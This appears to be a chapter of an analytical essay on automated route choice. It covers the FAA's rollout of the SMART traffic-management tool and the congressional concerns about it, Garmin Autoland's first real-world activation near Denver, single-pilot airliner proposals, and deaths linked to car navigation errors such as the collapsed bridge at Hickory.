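The FAA wanted this kind of prediction for the whole country. On 22 June 2026 it announced a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the company will supply two connected products. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the decades-old software that the Command Center uses to compare traffic with capacity. SMART will work inside it and use its data to suggest better schedules and routes, mainly before aircraft depart. The department complained that staff had to collect such data from many screens and spreadsheets.

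In April 2026, Daleo's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* quoted an industry executive who said the system would look ahead to flights between six months and a few hours away. The FAA then lacked dedicated funding to get the software ready within the next few years, but the software was in use five months later.

Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* describes the FAA's cautious June plan to start with high-altitude airspace between airports and expand as it validated the process. SMART began operating on 21 September around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and nearby Baltimore/Washington International. Three days earlier, Politico had reported that airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026).

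In October the FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On 10 November it announced that SMART would cover all 22 en route centres, the facilities whose controllers handle aircraft between airports. Members of Congress had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. The FAA expanded the system on day 50 of that period, which would have ended on 20 December.

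### One suggestion on its way to the cockpit

Suppose the flight from Dallas to New York is due to leave in three hours, and SMART predicts that storms will push too much traffic into the airspace along its route. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes the stages within the FAA, and *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026) adds the airline's part.

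| Who | What they do | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, and suggests a change | Nothing |
| FAA specialists in Washington | Analyse the output and forward suggestions to the Command Center | They need not forward it |
| Command Center | Sends suggestions to local facilities | It need not send it |
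| Managers of the local facility | Decide whether to put the change into effect | The change |
| Airline | Receives the proposed route and decides whether to take it | The new route |
| Controllers | Clear the aircraft and keep it apart from others | Any movement that would bring aircraft too close |

SMART proposes a new route, several groups of people must approve it, and the flight keeps its old route if any of them refuses. That puts the system at level 4 of the ladder. It has less power than the National Route Program gave airline dispatchers in 1995, because the dispatchers' routes took effect unless the FAA objected.

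People also have time to check SMART's routes. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and updates its forecasts and recommendations during the day. If a flight is three hours from departure, people can review a bad route before it does any harm. Even after takeoff, the captain, dispatcher and controller can change it in the usual way. The crew at Cali, by contrast, had to make sense of a new route in a few minutes, at night and between mountains.

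The number of approvals is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that four groups review each suggestion and each group catches half of the bad ones. If they work from separate information,

share of bad routes that get through = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

If all four look at the same prediction and overlook the same things, half of the bad routes get through, however many people sign off. The real situation is probably somewhere in between. A local manager knows things about the airspace that a specialist in Washington doesn't, and a dispatcher knows the aircraft's fuel and the airline's schedule. But SMART is meant to give everyone the same view, so an error in that view could mislead all of them.

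The airline's check may be less independent than it looks. Delta and United use Flyways, and the company that makes Flyways also makes SMART. The more data and forecasting code the two products share, the less independent a Delta dispatcher's test of a SMART route in Flyways would be. An outsider can't tell from the FAA's description how much they share, and it would be sensible for an airline to ask before relying on the comparison.

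The arrangement also separates authority from responsibility. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, but their facility's managers decide whether to accept a change that sends more aircraft through a sector. Lawmakers have asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. A controller can always turn an aircraft to avoid a collision, but a busy controller needs to be able to redirect the whole flow of traffic before that becomes necessary.

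### The savings on 180 flights

The FAA said on 10 November that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help since the launch. The average saving per flight was 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. Multiplying these out gives a sense of scale:

180 × 10 minutes = 30 hours

180 × 80 gallons = 14,400 gallons

180 flights / 50 days = 3.6 flights a day

Alaska Airlines alone operates about 1,500 flights a day, so SMART had affected only a tiny part of the country's traffic when the FAA extended it everywhere. Starting small is normal for a new system and fairly safe, but it means the evidence from the first 50 days covers few flights and probably few kinds of weather.

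The reroutes were also unevenly spread. Delta told Hurt that 29 of its flights accepted new routes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. Those reroutes made up about a sixth of the FAA's total. By the time of Hurt's article, the national figure had passed 200. The FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, said that one of the Atlanta reroutes had saved an hour.

Delta also supplied the only figure on acceptance, saying that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations that day, or 86 percent. The eight refusals show that local managers can reject recommendations in practice. It is impossible to judge whether 86 percent is a good rate without knowing how many of the 58 recommendations were good. A high rate could mean that the advice was sound, or that people tended to accept whatever they were given, as some pilots in the Flight Planning Testbed may have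 done with the poor route to San Antonio. One day in one region with an enthusiastic airline is also a poor basis for a national estimate.

The FAA's averages leave out the recommendations that somebody refused, at whichever stage. They leave out what happened to other flights, which is the problem that the crossing traffic at New York exposed. The figure that matters for passengers as a whole is

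net saving = time saved on rerouted flights − time lost on other flights

If a new route saves one aircraft 10 minutes but crosses a stream of departures, 15 other aircraft might each wait an extra minute. The average time saved by rerouted flights would go up, even though the flights together lose 5 minutes. SMART should be better at avoiding this than an airline because it has data on everyone's traffic, but the published averages can't confirm that it is.

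Measuring the savings also requires a comparison. The 10 minutes are presumably the difference between the route an aircraft flew and the one it would otherwise have flown, which can only be estimated. Traffic managers and dispatchers were rerouting flights around storms long before SMART, so they would have found better routes for some of the 180 flights anyway. For seven weeks before the national rollout, only some regions had SMART, which gave the FAA a partial comparison group. The comparison would have been rough because the regions differ in weather and traffic.

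The FAA could still improve on that by having the specialists in Washington record SMART's suggestions on randomly selected days without forwarding them, then seeing what traffic managers and airlines did on their own. This would mean missing some savings. The FAA would also need a full log of suggestions, refusals and reasons, and lawmakers have asked whether such a log exists.

None of the figures measure safety. A route between two storms that might merge could save 10 minutes and 80 gallons on most days.

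### The dispute over testing and staff

More than two dozen members of Congress wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford on 9 October to ask for a pause. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They also questioned holding the trial in Washington, because a collision there between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025.

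The lawmakers' detailed questions covered much of what someone would need to know to judge whether a handover was premature. They asked whether the FAA had completed its own formal safety review and whether it had shortened any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked how well SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. Other questions concerned a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", a designation that requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training. They requested either the paperwork or the official reason for not having it.

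The FAA had tried to calm these worries before the letter. In *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, Graham (2026) reported on 2 October that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia had had "a good conversation" with Bedford, which eased some of his concerns. Beyer still signed the letter a week later.

*Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Duffy responded on television by calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and saying that controllers would always control the airspace. His department added that the software makes recommendations for experts to consider and does not manage aircraft in flight. This is consistent with how the FAA handles suggestions, and it is a good answer to anyone who fears that a computer is separating aircraft. It is a weaker answer to the lawmakers' letter, which asked how anyone had tested SMART's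 advice and trained the people who receive it. That advice concerns strategic decisions about where traffic should go.

The controllers' union had taken a position similar to Duffy's before the launch. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that SMART was "about preplanning, not about somehow separating airplanes", and welcomed the prospect of a system that helps to manage the airspace before the day begins. He also insisted that humans would continue to separate aircraft and be responsible for lives. Daniels was supporting the idea of SMART months before controllers had to work with it, so his comments are weak evidence of how the FAA introduced it. Hurt found in November that some labour unions remained wary and warned that the wider modernisation must not diminish human jobs.

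Three days after the national rollout, on 13 November, a failure in the FAA's telecommunications stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. An estimated 1.5 million passengers had flights cancelled, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That explanation is plausible, nobody has published evidence against it, and the timing alone is not evidence of a connection.

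Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, sent another letter on 24 November. They called the rollout a "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked for the data the FAA had used to validate the system. They cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who objected to the speed of deployment. Committee Democrats had already requested an audit of the software in October.

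The report of retaliation is unproven. If true, it would matter a great deal, because an agency that punishes staff for objecting stops getting warnings from them and can later claim more easily that nobody warned it.

The letter also asked what would keep traffic moving if SMART itself failed. For now, traffic managers could probably go back to the methods they used in the summer. That will become harder as Flow Management Data and Services replaces the old software and the staff who planned without predictions retire. The FAA's safety case depends on people being able to work without the system's advice, so the agency will need to keep them in practice.

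Nobody has identified a dangerous route that SMART suggested, so the argument that the handover was premature rests so far on haste and missing documents. The FAA may have tested the system thoroughly without releasing the results, in which case publishing them could end much of the dispute. If it instead relied on the chain of approvals to make up for limited testing, the people in that chain may have had only days to learn how the tool works and where it makes mistakes.

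The lawmakers set a 30 November deadline for a reply. The FAA declined to comment to reporters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. No reply appears to have become public by early December.

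## Emergency systems that choose the airport and land the aircraft

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, chooses a route without anyone's agreement, whereas a SMART route needs the agreement of several offices before an aircraft flies it. If the pilot collapses, Autoland picks an airport, plans a path there, announces the plan by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. It takes over more of the strategic decision than any other system in civil aviation. The justification is that nobody could otherwise fly the aircraft.

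The idea for these systems came from a crash in October 1999. A Learjet lost cabin pressure, and its two pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it hit the ground in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Phil Straub, an executive vice president at the American cockpit electronics maker Garmin, told the aviation news service The Air Current that the accident was on his mind for years. Garmin began flight tests of its system in 2014 and received its first approval in 2020.

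In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) counted more than 15 aircraft models with the system by October 2026 but only one recorded use in a real emergency, during which both pilots were conscious.

### From the trigger to the runway

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a safety notice written when only three aircraft types had the system, lists three triggers. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also react to erratic flying by steadying the aircraft and checking whether the pilot responds. Finally, a loss of cabin pressure starts a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode. After the descent, Autoland checks for a response and takes over if it gets none.

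Once active, the system keeps the aircraft level, or climbs if terrain is nearby, while it chooses an airport. It sends an emergency code to radar and broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on 121.5 MHz, the shared emergency frequency. It then waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft. Next, it announces the airport, runway and minutes to landing, and turns the aircraft towards the airport. If the weather changes, the system may pick another airport and announce that too. Passengers can follow the route on a screen and press a button to talk to controllers.

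An airport qualifies only if it has a published approach that uses satellite or area navigation. The system compares qualifying airports on weather, wind and runway length, and favors those with a control tower. Garmin also lists fuel on board as a factor. The path avoids known terrain and obstacles, prohibited areas and significant weather. Long before the flight, engineers decided how much each factor counts, as with the weights in the Dallas example.

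The FAA notice is equally specific about what the system lacks, and The Air Current adds the last item in this table.

| What the system lacks | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Notices about closed or shortened runways | It may choose a runway that is out of use |
| A link to the collision-avoidance system | Other aircraft have to keep out of its way |
| Any means of following a controller's instructions | It may land against the flow of traffic |
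| Reports of poor braking, or of people and vehicles on the runway | It may land on a slippery or occupied runway |
| A substitute for GPS | If the signal fails, it flies straight on until the signal returns |
| A go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off a landing and climbs away | It continues an approach that a pilot might abandon |

On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the check for a response works like level 6, because the pilot has a limited time to veto the takeover. The veto doesn't cover the choice of airport, which is at level 7 because the system makes it and then informs everyone. Controllers normally have to clear a change of route, but here they can only move the other traffic. In *Emergency Autoland*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises air traffic organisations to work out beforehand how they would handle such an aircraft.

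A pilot can switch the system off at any time, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. This immediately returns control of the whole flight to the pilot. The pilot cannot choose a different airport and keep the automatic landing.

### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, at around 1:43 p.m., according to FLYING Magazine. It carried two pilots and no passengers. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), which quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

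Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said that neither pilot was incapacitated and that reports of incapacitation came only from the system's automatic messages. The crew had decided to leave Autoland on, which Townsley attributed to cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

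It is still unclear why Autoland activated with two conscious pilots aboard. According to the FAA notice, losing pressure does not start Autoland directly, because the system first checks whether anyone responds. The pilots could presumably have responded. They may have missed the prompt while dealing with masks and radios, or seen it and let the time run out. Townsley's statement fits either possibility, but only in the second did the pilots decide to hand over the flight. The notice also predates the King Air version, which may work differently.

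Controllers had to act on the automatic messages. A synthetic voice on the tower frequency reported "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30 right in 19 minutes. The tower controller told another pilot to make a full stop and warned that the King Air would probably stop on the runway. He then cleared the King Air to land on "any runway" if someone on board could hear him. This clearance could not affect the landing, because the system had already chosen a runway and cannot take instructions. The King Air flew a wide circle southeast of the airport to line up. When it was two miles out, the controller told another pilot that the airport was closed.

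Meanwhile, one of the King Air's pilots was talking on the emergency frequency. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, heard someone, apparently wearing an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. Another pilot in the area, Max Trescott, recorded one of the crew saying that they could use only that frequency. Somebody replied that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. The tower was telling other traffic that the King Air had no radio.

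The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, repeats the mistaken message and gives the pilot's incapacitation as the trigger. The FAA's early statement, in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), was more careful and said only that communication had been lost and a system had been activated. The FAA later told The Air Current that it was investigating. Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, appears to have published any findings by early December 2026.

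### The case for handing over when nobody can fly

Straub told The Air Current that the chances of a good outcome are "really quite low" once an aircraft has lost its crew. American data from the 1980s support this. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same decade, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time.

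Losing the only pilot does not always mean a crash. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes a flight in October 2024 on which the 78-year-old pilot of another King Air model had a fatal cardiac arrest. A passenger with no pilot certificate landed it at Bakersfield, California, with controllers giving guidance. It would be reckless to rely on this, but it means that the fair comparison is with whoever is left on board. The handover lowers the risk if

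chance that Autoland fails < chance that the people on board fail

Autoland's certification depends on comparing its risk with the risk of having whoever is on board land the aircraft. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Autoland fails once in 100 landings. If an untrained passenger would crash 80 times in 100, the system prevents 79 of those 80 crashes. But if two able pilots would crash once in 1,000 landings in the same emergency, leaving the system on makes a crash ten times as likely.

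Airliners have long been able to land automatically in fog, using two or three independent sets of critical equipment and suitable ground systems. Straub said that requiring the same reliability, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, would have kept Autoland out of most small aircraft. The FAA and EASA generally accepted lower standards because the system was for emergencies. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

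This was a sound decision for cases where the pilot has collapsed, and waiting until the system met airline standards would probably have led to deaths. The Denver landing adds little evidence that the system is reliable, because even a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of passing its first test. The flight tests and the analysis of possible failures are better evidence, but the safety case they supported assumed that the pilots could do nothing.

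### Able pilots who leave it on

The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA says partial incapacitation is enough, and US rules let a captain deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires. Buffalo River relied on that authority. King Air Magazine describes Autoland as a tool for other emergencies too, which is hard to reconcile with the manual.

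The crew's choice to leave Autoland on can reasonably be defended. Thin air impairs judgement, so a pilot who has just lost cabin pressure may misjudge whether they are fit to fly. Cancelling Autoland would also have left the crew to handle navigation, the radio and the descent all at once, in icing conditions over mountains. The Air Current compares the system to the parachute that Cirrus fits to its small aircraft and credits with saving 270 lives since 2002. Some pilots have used the parachute when they might have landed by hand, and other pilots criticised them for it. Such criticism could do more harm than an unnecessary activation if it makes the next pilot hesitate.

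Two able pilots watching Autoland may also be safer than either Autoland or the pilots alone, but only if the pilots can catch its mistakes. The manual supplement gives them little help, because it describes the system in general terms and does not mention that Autoland cannot go around. At 120 knots, a crew that came out of cloud half a mile from the runway and saw a snowplough on it would have 15 seconds to realise that Autoland was going to land anyway, disconnect it and climb away. The radio restriction makes this harder, because a controller who could see the snowplough might be calling on a frequency on which the crew could not reply.

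The crew's decision was therefore defensible in the first minutes, when they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It is less clear why they kept Autoland on until landing, which was still 19 minutes away when the system announced its runway near the airport. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

Garmin could have foreseen that some pilots would be awake when Autoland took over, because a loss of cabin pressure can trigger the system and pilots train to put on oxygen masks as soon as pressure drops. Garmin's designers appear to have expected such pilots to take back control. They worried more about frantic passengers, so they kept the passengers' touchscreen away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

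The system may have been ready for unconscious pilots but not for conscious ones who wanted its help. Letting a crew change frequency without cancelling the landing would fix part of the problem, and so would letting them correct the message about incapacitation. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer than dividing it between person and machine, because it leaves less room for misunderstandings between them. Her argument favours Autoland's all-or-nothing design when the pilot is unconscious. When the crew is awake, that design leaves the pilots accountable for a landing they can stop but not adjust. The Air Current concludes that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone badly, whether or not they had the information to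 supervise it.

### Airliners, and flying with one pilot

If the cabin of a long-range Airbus A350 loses pressure and the pilots don't react within 15 seconds, the autopilot descends to a safer altitude, but it does not choose a new destination. Aviation Week's *Airbus Adds Autonomous Emergency Diversion Capability In Flight Tests* describes DragonFly, a research project that automated the choice of destination on an A350 test aircraft. The software selected an airport based on terrain, weather and airspace, and planned a path to it. Cameras and machine-learning models then identified the runway for the landing.

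DragonFly also communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre, so a dispatcher would at least know about the new route. Airbus (2023) reported this capability but gave no success rate. The tests covered a limited number of airports, while the goal was more than 2,000. A later project, Optimate, includes a digital assistant meant to interpret controllers' clearances, which Garmin's system cannot do. Airbus (2026) plans to finish the project with a fully automated gate-to-gate A350 flight before deciding whether to turn the research into a product.

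Manufacturers have another reason to want such systems. They have proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone, which would allow smaller crews on long flights. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied this idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using surveys, interviews and simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody can currently show it would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

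Incapacitation is hard to detect. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a person. If the other pilot is asleep, waking them may not be enough, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. A sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, which is higher than in the emergency near Denver, leaves 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness for the sleeping pilot to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask.

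In the simulator trials, a pilot flying alone with a sick passenger aboard also chose the wrong airport for the diversion. The mistake lasted until the second pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. One error in a small experiment can't show how often lone pilots choose badly, but it does show that a second pilot can catch a bad route. A system like DragonFly would have to catch such mistakes as well as act when nobody responds.

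Flying an airliner with only one pilot would require more. In their report on the idea, Rutten and colleagues concluded that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, including choosing an airport and getting there, in case the pilot collapsed. The pilot would mostly monitor the automation and decide what to do in situations nobody had foreseen, which is the kind of job Bainbridge warned about.

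The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization supports this by quoting the conclusion of EASA's own study. EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flying first. A decision on smaller crews is unlikely before the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*.

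The argument for Autoland does not apply to these plans. Garmin's system helps when a pilot is unexpectedly incapacitated, so even an imperfect landing system is much better than having no one able to fly. An airline that takes a pilot out of the cockpit does so by choice, so the automation replacing that pilot should be compared with a second pilot.

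## Satellite navigation in cars

Garmin needed regulators' approval before Autoland could choose an airport, but a service that chooses roads for drivers needs no approval. Carmakers began selling satellite navigation in the 1990s, and Google put free turn-by-turn directions on phones in 2009. Drivers handed over much of their route choice by buying a device or downloading an app. The SAE levels do not reflect this change because they leave out route choice.

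The driver formally keeps much of the authority. A typical service shows two or three routes with one highlighted, which puts it at level 3 or 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Some services reach level 6 during the trip, because they switch to a faster route unless the driver declines within a few seconds. Even then, the driver can refuse by not making the turn. But drivers often have no reason to refuse. In interviews for *Driving with Guidance* (2023), people said they used navigation even in areas they knew, to check the traffic. One followed the technology because they distrusted their own instincts.

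### From a map to a spoken instruction

A navigation service first turns the destination address into coordinates. Its map lists details of each road segment, such as its length, its speed limit and whether it is one-way. Ideally it also lists the surface, the width and the clearance under bridges. Phones running the service transmit their positions and speeds. The service matches each phone to the nearest road, averages the speeds on each road, and uses records from earlier weeks to predict how fast traffic will be moving when the driver reaches that road.

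The service then runs the same kind of search as in the Dallas example, using these predictions for most of the weights. It breaks the resulting path into instructions and searches again if the driver misses a turn or the traffic changes.

Navigation services can easily detect slow traffic from the phones in the cars. A road that nobody can use produces no such measurements, so services have to learn of closures in other ways. Road authorities publish closures, users send in reports, and mapping staff or software compare the map with satellite and street-level pictures. But a road authority may publish nothing about a private road, and users' reports can be false. Some residents have reported crashes that never happened to drive away traffic that the navigation app Waze had sent down their streets. A service therefore has good reason to check a report before updating the map, but this leaves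 any real error in place until someone has checked.

The lack of measurements is also evidence. Suppose that one phone a day, on average, used to cross a quiet bridge. If the crossings were independent of one another,

chance of no crossings in n days = e^(−n)

After ten days with no crossings, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. A service that looked for such gaps in traffic would also flag locked gates and roads that close for the winter, but sending drivers around those would usually add only a few minutes to the trip.

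### Catastrophes in the news

No police force or safety agency that researchers contacted kept a record of accidents involving navigation devices. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, therefore borrowed a method from public health and collected news stories. They searched a newspaper database for English-language reports from 2010 onwards, refining their keywords as they went, and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicate reports left 158 separate incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified these incidents after checking on 40 shared articles that they largely agreed.

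Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and 51 of those involved a single vehicle. Another 31 incidents left people stranded, 25 were long detours, 7 involved driving on the wrong side of the road and 5 were trespasses. In all, 52 people died. The researchers could identify a technological cause in 120 incidents.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Width, surface or other physical features of the road missing or wrong | 30 | A British family spent four days stranded on a muddy, unsealed road in Australia |
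| Clearance height missing or wrong | 17 | Trucks hit low bridges |
| Other attributes missing or wrong | 17 | A navigation device sent a driver up a private driveway |
| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 | A couple chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada and were stranded for 49 days; the husband died |
| Confusing instructions or display | 18 | A driver told to turn right at night turned onto a railway track beside the slip road |
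| Wrong place with a similar name | 8 | Skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away |

In the other 12, the service had put an address in the wrong spot or the map had a road missing or misplaced.

Many of these incidents had little to do with the choice of route. Distraction contributed to 21 of the fatal incidents, including one in which a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020), a follow-up that used other methods, attributes 47 of the 158 incidents to dangerous recommended routes, which matches the total of the table's first two rows. That count is somewhat narrow because it leaves out the couple in Nevada. Adding all 18 incidents involving route preferences would raise the share from 30 to 41 percent.

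None of this shows how dangerous navigation is. A rate would be

incidents caused by the recommended route / trips that followed a recommended route

and the sample supplies neither number. Newspapers prefer fatal and unusual events, which inflates their share. On the other hand, when a driver dies alone and nobody checks the device, its role never becomes known. Lin and colleagues discuss both biases, and note that 97 percent of their articles came from five English-speaking countries. A fair judgement would also need to know how often drivers with paper maps ended up on the same dirt roads.

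Of the incidents where the articles showed whether the driver was local, 78 percent involved drivers from outside the area. This doesn't establish Lin and colleagues' inference that visitors run a much greater risk, because people probably use navigation more when they are away from home. But visitors are also less able to catch a bad route than locals, who know, for example, that a bridge is out.

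### Philip Paxson and the bridge at Hickory

Only three of the 120 incidents involved a temporary blockage, so a death at a missing bridge is unusual. The case is still useful because somebody nearly always knows that a bridge is gone.

Philip Paxson left his daughter's ninth birthday party at a house in Hickory, North Carolina, at about 11 p.m. on 30 September 2022, in the rain. He lived about four miles away but had not been to the house before. According to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps gave him a route across Snow Creek, where the bridge had collapsed in 2013. His Jeep fell about 20 feet into the creek and he drowned.

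Residents had known for nine years that the bridge had collapsed. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports that one of them used Google's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn that the map was directing drivers over it. She wrote again that November, and Google confirmed that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The lawsuit alleges that Google took no further action and could have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. WCNC Charlotte (2023), a local television station, reviewed a screenshot in which MapQuest, a rival service, showed a gap in the road.

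State troopers also found no barriers or signs at the edge. The Highway Patrol said earlier barriers had been removed because of vandalism, according to Straight Arrow News' *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*. The road was private, and both the county and the state said they had no authority to repair it. The developers had never transferred the road to the state, and their company had dissolved.

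It is hard to see how Paxson could have caught the error in time. His speed is unknown, but a driver doing 35 miles an hour covers 15.6 metres every second. With 1.5 seconds to react and moderately hard braking on a wet road,

stopping distance = 15.6 × 1.5 + 15.6² / (2 × 5) ≈ 48 metres

Dipped headlights illuminate roughly that much road, and a hole reflects almost no light, so a driver might not recognise the gap until it was too late to stop. A reflective barrier would have been visible from much farther away.

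After the death, residents put concrete barricades on both sides of the gap before the end of 2022, but Google took longer to correct its map. The family's lawyers reported the collapse again in October 2022, and according to the lawsuit, the map still showed a usable road in April 2023. Shortly after the family sued in September 2023, SFGATE found Google Maps still recommending the bridge one afternoon, in a report reposted by Hiru News. The route appeared to be fixed by 5 p.m.

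The family accuses Google of negligence and gross negligence, and is also suing a man and two companies it holds responsible for the bridge. Google expressed its sympathies and said it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) criticised how Google had handled the reports but doubted that its conduct amounted to negligence.

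*Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a McGraw Hill teaching note for business law classes, points to contributory negligence as a possible defence for Google. Under this rule, which few American states still have, a person who was even slightly careless can lose the whole claim. It does not normally defeat a claim of gross negligence, so the two ignored reports could matter a great deal. In *Can Google Maps be held liable for negligence?*, Wasser (2023) asks whether navigation is a product or a service. Many states hold the maker of a defective product liable even if it took care, but North Carolina does not, so the question matters more elsewhere. No judgment or settlement in the Paxson case appears to have become public by early December 2026.

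By the test set out earlier, continuing to rely on Google Maps at Snow Creek after September 2020 was premature, though using it to get home from a party was not premature in general. The map was wrong, a stranger at night could not easily catch the mistake, and Google had the information it needed to correct it. Paxson did not have that information, and no regulator or inspector was responsible for asking Google for it.

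### The bridge near Bareilly

On 24 November 2024, three men died when their car fell from a bridge over the Ramganga river near Bareilly in Uttar Pradesh, India. Many reports called the bridge unfinished. A police officer quoted in NewsDrum's *UP* said that floods earlier that year had swept away the front of the bridge and that the navigation system had not been updated. Police suspected that the system had misled the driver.

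Sources disagree about when the car fell. NewsDrum puts the fall at around 10 a.m., but SAYS's *3 Die After GPS Leads Car Off Incomplete Bridge In India*, which draws on *The Times of India*, describes a 15-metre fall in the dark and villagers spotting the car in the morning. The time matters for judging the driver because he would have had a much better chance of seeing the gap in daylight. At night, he would have been in nearly the same position as Paxson.

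Local people knew the place was dangerous and told reporters about several earlier accidents there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *3 Killed in UP Bridge Accident, Google Maps Blamed*, which also says the bridge lacked adequate barricades and warning signs. The day after the crash, police opened a case against four engineers from the state's public works department and an unnamed Google Maps official, India TV's *Bareilly bridge tragedy* (2024) reports. Opening a case starts an investigation and does not establish guilt. No outcome appears to be public.

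The case against Google is weaker here than at Hickory because the map had been out of date for months rather than nine years, and there is no public evidence that anyone had reported the damage to the company. The case against the road authority is stronger because a public works department can be expected to learn when a flood takes part of a bridge, and it can block the road whether or not any map changes. A barricade is the better safeguard because it also protects drivers who aren't using navigation. A corrected map is still worth having because vandals can remove a barricade, as they did at Hickory.

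### Many drivers on one route

A route that is good for each driver can be bad for everyone when many drivers take it. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes an example near San Bernardino. Every Easter, holiday traffic jams the A13 motorway, navigation systems redirect drivers through the surrounding villages, and residents can't get through.

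A small example with invented numbers shows how the benefit disappears. Suppose a jammed motorway takes 30 minutes however many drivers leave it, and a village road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars that use it. If n cars divert,

total time saved = n × (15 − n/20) minutes

| Cars diverted | Minutes on the village road | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.5 | 625 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 1,125 |
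| 300 | 30 | 0 |

A service that always gives each driver the fastest route will keep diverting cars until the two roads take equally long, which happens here at 300 cars. By then nobody saves any time and the village is full of traffic. Stopping at 150 would save the most time overall, but the service would have to leave some drivers on the slower road. In reality the motorway would speed up as cars left it, so some benefit would remain. Either way, the calculation excludes the villagers' delays. Air traffic managers at New York could arbitrate impartially between airlines, but road traffic seldom has an impartial authority that can tell a private navigation company what to recommend.

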